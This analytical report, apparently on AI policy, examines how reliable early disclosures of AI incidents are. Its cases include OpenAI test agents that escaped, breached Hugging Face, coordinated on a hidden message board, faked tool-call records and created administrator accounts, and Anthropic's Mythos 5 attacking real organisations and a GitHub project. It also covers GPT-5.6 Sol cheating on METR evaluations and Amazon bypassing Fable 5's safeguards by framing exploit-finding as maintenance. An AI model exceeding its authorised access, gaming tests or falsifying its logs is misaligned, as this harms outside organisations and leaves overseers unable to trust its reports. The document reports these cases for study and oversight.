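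OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own servers, which OpenAI didn't yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison's (2026) favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to warn Hugging Face.

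OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public a day later, on 21 July. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline, counted from when OpenAI made the connection, would therefore have saved almost no time.

Sharing technical clues sooner might have saved more time. Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. If it already had the name when OpenAI first contacted it on 17 July, the two companies might have found the source three days earlier by comparing their findings.

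The slow detection demonstrably harmed OpenAI. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, and nobody has shown that learning the source a week later caused it further harm. At OpenAI, agents kept moving through the research network until 19 July, when they gained administrator control of a computing cluster. Some of them used key material and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. In the clean-up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

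The agents did not raise the alarm either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. They found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

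### What the first accounts got right and wrong

OpenAI (2026) labelled its 21 July account "preliminary" and later added dated updates to the top of the page. By 26 August, OpenAI's full report and the METR and Redwood investigation had supplied most of the missing information.

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | August reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agents? | Unknown | OpenAI's: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model | OpenAI's: about 95% from an internal research model, 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol |
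| How many agents? | A "swarm" | No figure | About 700 in the attack, from about 1,200 on the message board |
| Why? | No motive given | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| What did they reach? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | Test solutions in a production database | Also four private code repositories and administrator-level access |
| Had agents escaped before? | Unknown | Not mentioned | Yes, from May |

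Hugging Face's first account was largely accurate on the facts the company could observe. Hugging Face correctly said that AI agents had run the whole attack. It reported more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The first account understated how far the agents had got, but in it Hugging Face also said that it was still assessing the damage.

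The weakest part of Hugging Face's post was about which model the attacker had used. The company couldn't tell from its own logs and said it didn't know, but it suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents came from a developer's own test. An official who had cited the post as a reason to restrict open-weight models would have been acting on a guess.

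OpenAI's first account was weakest on motive. OpenAI said "all evidence" suggested the models were fixated on finding a solution to the test, but agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the July message board. They kept going because, from reading the published ExploitGym paper, they expected a second check that would test whether they had used the intended flaw. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

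The August evidence on motive is fairly weak. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour, but had no time to check the labels carefully. The system labeled 97 agents as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30. OpenAI still described looking up solutions as "a primary driver" in August, so its July account of motive was more incomplete than false.

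The missing part matters in practice, though. If agents are only trying to get the answers, a company can respond by hiding them better. But agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the scorer may also falsify the record of what they did. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls (the commands an agent issues). The fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, but anyone using such logs to verify an incident needs to know that the logs can be unreliable.

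Press coverage also introduced an error. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not have considered its work cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very rarely stopped because of it. They checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, though the quotations they give are hard to interpret any other way. Someone relying on Fortune's account might have thought that clearer instructions would solve the problem.

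OpenAI's omissions were more serious than its mistakes. On 21 July it described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the escapes in May and June. It first described the secret message board on 5 August, at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI may not have known some of this in July, but its own responders had seen a message board on 27 June.

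OpenAI's 28 July statement also left out a fact relevant to release decisions. OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and no one has shown otherwise. But according to the August report, a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, had helped take over OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training differed from Astra's, but someone assessing Astra in July would still have wanted to know about the takeover.

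OpenAI corrected and expanded its account openly. On 28 July it said the "pre-release model" was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed for the first time that the agents had used four accounts on outside services during the breach. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean early reporting failed, and that the real failure would be to change the claims silently. The dated updates support his argument, at least for readers who went back to the page.

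### What the extra weeks added

The METR and Redwood investigation shows unusually clearly what more checking can achieve, because its appendix describes the successive drafts. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They started on 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. In their first draft, on 1 August, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

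The investigators submitted a longer draft on 7 August, after a second visit. In it, they reported that a sampling check during the visit had suggested that the transcripts they had seen covered only a minority of the agents' activity. On 12 August, OpenAI estimated that share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in faking tool calls, and that they themselves had mistaken an agent's name for the name of a project phase.

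Publishing the first draft would have given the public some basic facts 25 days sooner, but would have left out the faked records. A short statement on 1 August, limited to the models involved and the existence of the message board, could have avoided most of that problem. METR has suggested something similar, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It thinks full investigations may take weeks or months, while narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner.

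Even the August version isn't a complete check on OpenAI. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the May escapes and the later takeover of its cluster. It could also remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but they acknowledge that they made some judgement calls partly because they didn't want to deter companies from inviting investigators. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and it made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time.

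### Who could have used the early version

Hugging Face's users could act on the 16 July post at once. Its advice to replace access tokens took minutes to follow and was sound whoever the attacker was. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, passed the news on in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) on 21 July, before it could have known much about OpenAI's role.

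Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. Other security teams could also learn from this to have such a model ready before an attack, and they didn't need further verification to do so.

OpenAI's 21 July account was most useful to other developers. It gave them reason to search their own logs for agents that had left a test environment, and after the breach became known, several found incidents they had missed. They would also have benefited from knowing then that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Another company running the test could have removed those tasks in an afternoon, but OpenAI did not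 publish the figures until 26 August.

A regulator could have used the July accounts to request the logs, ask about earlier escapes and perhaps seek a pause in similar tests. The accounts contained too little evidence to support a rule about a particular kind of model, and they would have misled anyone designing a remedy around the supposed motive.

### The Medicare and Google delays

The delay was far longer in Australia. An AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September.

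How much a deadline could have helped depends on when the developer noticed the access. If it knew on the first day, a 15-day limit would have brought the news to Canberra by 3 July, 69 days sooner. If it found the access in early September while going through old logs, the limit would have saved a few days at most. Without a firm detection date, it would be unfair to attribute all 84 days to either slow notification or slow detection.

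The harm from the delay is equally hard to establish. No injury to patients or misuse of their records has been shown to result from it. The government did lose 84 days in which it could have checked the portal and closed any weakness. Many organisations also delete detailed logs after a few months, so a late warning may leave less to investigate.

Google confirmed in September that it had had an incident in May. The gap was between 93 and 152 days, depending on the exact dates, and even the shortest possible gap is longer than Manifold's median. The dates alone don't show how long Google had known about the incident or that the silence hurt anyone.

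Companies could easily improve their reporting by stating in every disclosure when they first noticed the incident. They seem to leave out many such details. In Manifold's 59 cases, only 24% of the disclosures included the full root cause, and 12% included the exact model and version.

### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In one case, according to the Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package published by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems are the most likely to have been harmed by a late warning, since they could have removed the package sooner, though how much sooner depends on when Anthropic could have told them.

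The first count was also too low. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model getting into outside systems. If Anthropic had waited for a complete count, it would have withheld the first three cases for another six weeks.

The false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took about two months to notice, was mainly a failure of detection. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form.

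The police had good reason to complain, because a false tip can send detectives after an innocent person. This tip didn't, because the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The delay therefore seems not to have harmed the investigation. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

The visa applications are a better argument for a deadline. Anthropic knew about them for one to three weeks before it told the State Department, and a 72-hour limit would have removed most of that delay. Officials could have withdrawn the false applications before anyone processed them, although it isn't clear that any were processed.

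Some of the delay in reporting the attack on a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, led to better evidence. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Mythos 5 on a simulated network. After the model's first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. AISI and Anthropic published their reviews on 23 October, at least 84 days after the attack.

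By then Anthropic had rerun the episode many times from one point in the transcript. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of those runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In July there was only one transcript, which couldn't have shown whether the problem was specific to Mythos 5 or common to AI agents in general.

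A warning didn't have to wait for the comparison, however. A limited group of organisations had access to Mythos 5 over the summer, and a confidential notice in July could have told them to keep it away from real code projects. The risk to them was probably smaller than in the test, where Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses with its general releases. No one has traced a second attack of this kind to the lack of a warning. The British government also had some knowledge of the incident, since AISI, which is part of the government, ran the test.

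### When outsiders find it, and when the target publishes

Transluce, an outside laboratory that evaluates AI systems, made the first public report of the Canadian incident. It found that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. It told the government on 28 September, 111 days after the second attempt. The Associated Press reports that Transluce couldn't confidently link the agents to OpenAI, although their behaviour resembled activity it had recently attributed to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The government saw no sign of a compromise, so the delay caused no known harm. A reporting deadline for developers would not have led to an earlier report if no developer had noticed the attempts.

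Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs reported faster, publishing their accounts in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events in October, during an outside evaluation of AI alignment that involved Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they didn't reach any private data. The gap between the first event and the report was at most 60 days (1 October to 30 November), ten fewer than Manifold's median, and it may have been much shorter.

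The organisation that the agents targeted and the company involved in the test each published an account, so readers can compare the two. After the Hugging Face breach, too, the public heard first from the target and then from the developer. In the Philadelphia case, the target did not know about the incident until Anthropic contacted it.

Epoch AI also chose to publish a near miss, a category that the Frontier Model Forum would leave to voluntary reporting. Epoch AI's report shows that voluntary reporting can be quick. But Epoch AI studies AI and was the affected party, so it had much less to lose by publishing than a developer whose own model had misbehaved.

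## How often early findings turn out to be wrong

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack didn't fully explain the motive, and Anthropic's first count of breaches was too low, but both companies were right that their models had attacked real organisations. Correcting a test result likewise doesn't always overturn the conclusion people drew from it. METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI all published corrections to widely used AI tests in 2026, with quite different consequences.

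| Test | What the correction found | What happened to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons (March) | Recent values up to 20% too high | The rapid rise remained |
| FrontierMath (June) | Errors in 42% of problems | Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed much the same |
| SWE-bench Verified (February) | Flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited problems; models had seen some of the answers | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
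| SWE-bench Pro (later in 2026) | About 30% of tasks broken | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test |

### A 20% error in a rough measurement

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

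METR gives each model about 230 tasks, several times each, and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours in March 2026, and a β of about 0.6 roughly matches METR's other figures for the model. The formula then gives a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task and an 80% chance on a task of about 1.2 hours.

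That month, METR (2026) explained a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. An extra term in the calculation pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

The 20% cut is small compared with the trend. In January, a lead researcher on the original time-horizon paper wrote for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, horizons make up a 20% cut in about five weeks, so someone who relied on the old figures would have thought AI was about five weeks further along than it was. Few decisions about a model depend on a difference that small.

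The same author complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The remaining uncertainty is much larger than the error METR fixed. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

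Better performance can even lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the change made the curve steeper.

METR publishes its analysis code and data, so an outsider could have found the 20% error without running any models. But checking the code would not have fixed the problem with the choice of tasks. That requires more long tasks, which take time to build and test on people.

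### Wrong answers in the answer key

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI announced this before people had finished checking the flags, and said it believed most of them were valid.

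The full check took another month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed 12. The early notice was right about the errors but somewhat understated them. It also gave anyone using the scores a month's warning.

The errors had made AI look worse at mathematics than it was. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's account, puts GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier at about 35% before the correction and about 72.5% after it. Epoch AI corrected 12 of that tier's original 50 problems and removed seven. If GPT-5.5 had got all 12 corrected problems right, that would have raised its score to roughly 70%. So either it could solve nearly all of them, or the two test runs also differed in some other way.

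Digital Applied says the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so a customer choosing between two models would have lost little by using the old scores. But if a rule had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the hardest tier, it would have applied to GPT-5.5 in June but not in May, even though the model hadn't changed.

Two scores can also differ without either being wrong. In April 2025, Epoch AI's own test of OpenAI's o3 model gave a FrontierMath score of about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had first announced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that the earlier figure came from a pre-release version of the model and that the set of problems had changed since then. An official comparing the two scores would need to know which versions of the model and test were used before accusing anyone of exaggeration.

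### When the check needs checking

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a bug description and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model can't see. The benchmark is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept the ones that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many flaws that the review missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the o3 model hadn't consistently solved, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of these couldn't score above about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

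OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined had seen some of the problems or answers in training. Some models could reproduce the original programmer's fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from this exposure. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores while exposure in training raised them, and nobody could tell from a score alone which effect was larger.

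OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, but later audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set is broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks among them.

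Again the flaws worked in both directions. Some tests rejected correct work, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

Reproducing the scores didn't reveal any of this. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety had reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 to make sure its setup worked. The figures matched because both organisations were using the same flawed tasks. Reading what the models had done was more informative. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

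Unchecked results can understate what AI can do as well as exaggerate it. METR's error made recent models look stronger, Epoch AI's made them look weaker, and the two coding tests had flaws of both kinds. An official therefore can't correct for these errors by discounting every alarming score.

### Three answers for one model

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that none of them was robust, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

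| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

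The highest figure is probably the least useful of the three, since a model that steals the answer to a long task hasn't shown that it can do it. But the lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. If METR had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers wouldn't have known that a different scoring rule gave a result 24 times as large.

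METR did judge, more narrowly, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A regulator could reasonably have used METR's judgement to decide against an emergency measure, but would have been unwise to treat it as independent confirmation that the model was safe.

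The part of METR's assessment that looks worst in hindsight was a qualitative judgment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and hiding what it had done, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. The next day, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue. Two weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol and another model attacked Hugging Face. METR was right that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, but OpenAI didn't respond adequately to what it detected.

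### A quick report with a narrow claim

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much faster than most to report that agents it was testing had attacked a GitHub project. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI announced the incident on 4 August, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. AISI and Anthropic published follow-up reviews on 23 October, 80 days after the announcement.

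AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had found no resulting harm.

AISI claimed only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". It said it couldn't tell how likely the behaviour was in other settings, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It also disclosed that it had misconfigured a prompt in some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI said this only partly explained the behaviour, because agents had also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

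Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often each model does this, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. The gap between the models could partly reflect which agents happened to find the accounts and instructions.

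In Anthropic's later reruns, Mythos 5 repeated the attack far more often than three other models did, which supports the idea that it was unusual. But the reruns all started from one point in a single transcript, so they don't provide a general rate either. The August account claimed little, so it isn't surprising that the reruns added to it without contradicting it.

Willison (2026) also included the caveats in a blog post the next day, quoting AISI's statement that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

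### Incidents that never happened

AISI had transcripts of everything its agents did. Some of the best-known claims about AI incidents had nothing of the kind behind them.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone was rewarded for destroying missile sites. When its operator kept calling off strikes, the drone killed the operator in the simulation. The society published a summary of the talk, and within days news outlets around the world had picked it up. Some headlines left out the word "simulation", so readers could think a person had died.

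There had been no simulation either. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run one and said Colonel Hamilton's remarks were meant to be anecdotal. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He maintained that the outcome was plausible. Perhaps it is, and that would be a reason to run an experiment, but it can't replace the result. A reporter who had asked the Air Force for the simulation's date or the system's name would have found the problem before publishing.

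In the second case, researchers at MIT Sloan's cybersecurity group and Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software, released a working paper in 2025 on about 2,800 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They attributed about 80% of the attacks to criminals who used AI. MIT Sloan promoted the figure in an article that September. Security researchers, most prominently Kevin Beaumont, objected that the paper gave no good evidence for the figure and listed criminal groups as AI users without showing that they were.

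MIT took the paper down that autumn and replaced it with a notice that the authors were updating it in response to reviews and feedback. The notice didn't admit that the figure was false. No reliable figure has taken its place, so the true share might be anywhere from very small to quite large. The 80% figure should never have entered a policy document, because outsiders couldn't see how the authors had decided that any given attack involved AI.

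Both claims came from people with relevant expertise and supported something many readers already believed, but neither came with records that outsiders could examine. The corrections reached the public fairly quickly once somebody challenged the claims, but the experiments on corrected warehouse-fire stories suggest that some readers kept believing the first version.

Accurate reports can also produce an inflated count when several describe the same problem. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, investigated an incident involving one of its test environments. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that several public disclosures by its customers concern the same underlying issue, which a customer first disclosed on 30 July. That customer was presumably Anthropic, which announced its three breaches that day. Irregular has an interest in making the number look small,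 but if it is right, anyone who counted each disclosure as a separate failure overstated how often such tests go wrong. Shared incident ID numbers, like those in Sidhu and colleagues' template, would make duplicates easier to spot.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have tried to measure how often early findings change. Many of them post a preprint, a paper that no journal has yet reviewed, and publish a reviewed version later. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley et al., 2022) compared the two versions of papers that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The abstract's conclusions had definite changes in 17.2% of papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of papers on other subjects. Most of these changes didn't alter the overall message.

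That is encouraging for early sharing, but the sample makes preprints look more reliable than they are. It includes only preprints that a journal accepted quickly, so it leaves out any that were too poor to publish. The journal version is also the standard for comparison, so a paper that was wrong in both versions counts as unchanged.

Two announcements from spring 2020 show that peer review can be a poor guide to whether a finding is reliable. RECOVERY was a large British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. On 16 June, its leaders announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had reduced deaths by about 35% among patients on ventilators and by 20% among others receiving oxygen, but had shown no benefit for patients who needed neither. Britain's health service began using the drug for COVID-19 that day, before the researchers had released any paper.

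The finding held up when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results a month later, with reductions of 36% and 18%. Waiting for the journal would have changed the figures by a point or two and delayed a life-saving treatment by a month during a pandemic.

The other finding had already been through peer review. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study reporting that COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were trying against the disease, were more likely to die. The study used records that a small company called Surgisphere said it had collected from about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial.

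Outside researchers soon noticed problems in the data, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking for the data to be checked, and Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full records. The WHO restarted that part of its trial on 3 June. The next day, three of the paper's four authors retracted it, 13 days after publication.

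The pause did little damage. The RECOVERY investigators announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine hadn't helped their patients, and the WHO dropped the drug from its own trial later that month. If the drug had worked, the pause would have delayed the proof. The pause was still easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the WHO could reverse it in days and used the time to review its own trial's data.

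### What makes an early finding reliable

RECOVERY's press release came out faster and with less review than the Surgisphere paper, but it had much better evidence behind it. RECOVERY's leaders had randomly assigned about 6,400 patients to dexamethasone or usual care. The main outcome, chosen beforehand, was death within 28 days, which leaves little room for interpretation. Neither Surgisphere's co-authors nor the journal's reviewers had ever seen the raw records.

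The AI cases differ in the same way. AISI and Hugging Face were describing events in their own systems, and others could later examine the logs. Hamilton was retelling a scenario, and the ransomware paper classified attacks by a method that outsiders couldn't follow. An official who receives an unverified report, such as Amazon's on Claude Fable 5, can learn a lot on the first day by asking whether its author observed the behaviour directly and whether another team can have the records.

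Early observations of what a system did have generally held up better than explanations of why. For example, Hugging Face was right that AI agents had attacked it, but its guesses about the type of model were wrong. Rankings have held up better than absolute scores, at least on FrontierMath. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but estimating how often it happens takes many independent cases. These patterns come from a handful of cases that attracted attention, so they are rules of thumb at best.

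The medical figures are the wrong ones to use for early AI findings, and relying on them could determine whether an official restricts a model. If about one early finding in six changes, as in medicine, the official might put the chance that an alarming report is right at about 83%. In the worked example with a five-day check, restricting the model makes sense when that chance is above 60%, so the official would restrict it. With the 30% from the example's own test, the official would wait.

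Medical research may be the wrong field to compare with AI. Researchers have usually spent months on a preprint and expect reviewers to go through it, while a company may write its first incident report in two days with its lawyers present. Brierley and colleagues counted changes to the wording of abstracts, not false alarms. Patients also respond to a steroid in much the same way from one month to the next, but a developer can change a model or its filters between the first test and the second. And when many AI developers use the same flawed test, their results can all be wrong.

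Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for AI incident reports. Famous cases can't be used to estimate one, because a false story about a killer drone gets far more attention than an accurate report about a misconfigured server. Someone would need a complete list of first reports, compiled before anyone knew which were accurate. The EU's AI Office may be able to do this, since companies that follow its Code of Practice file an initial report and later a final one for every serious incident.

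Such a study should score the parts of each report separately: whether the event happened, which system was involved, how much harm it did and what caused it. Norwell, the invented company with the deleted files, was right about the event and the system but wrong about the number of customers affected. A single error rate would put its report in the same category as the drone story.

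## The Fable 5 suspension: a government acts on an unverified report

In June 2026 Amazon reported that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic later confirmed this. The danger posed by the finding is much less certain, but the US government forced the model offline about a day after hearing of it.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to anyone but had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

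Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers got the model to look for security flaws by presenting the job as routine software maintenance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. According to the article, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

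On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Under the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

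Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days under the controls.

### The 90 minutes and the phone calls

Most accounts mention a 90-minute deadline but disagree about when it began. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. In that account, the deadline passed at 2:30, nearly three hours before the formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the order, which would put the deadline at about 6:50. Spencer Fane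 and Gizmodo also link the deadline to the order.

If the 1 p.m. account is right, Anthropic let an informal deadline pass and the government then used its legal powers. If the later account is right, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a legal order. In both accounts, Fable 5 stayed online for hours after the deadline.

Accounts also differ on who alerted the government. Herrera and Nolan describe a chance remark that led to a call with Bessent. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* says Jassy went to Bessent, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but doesn't name them or describe what they said. They may have had their own findings, or they may have been repeating Amazon's, in which case their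 calls added little evidence.

It isn't clear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

### The administration's case

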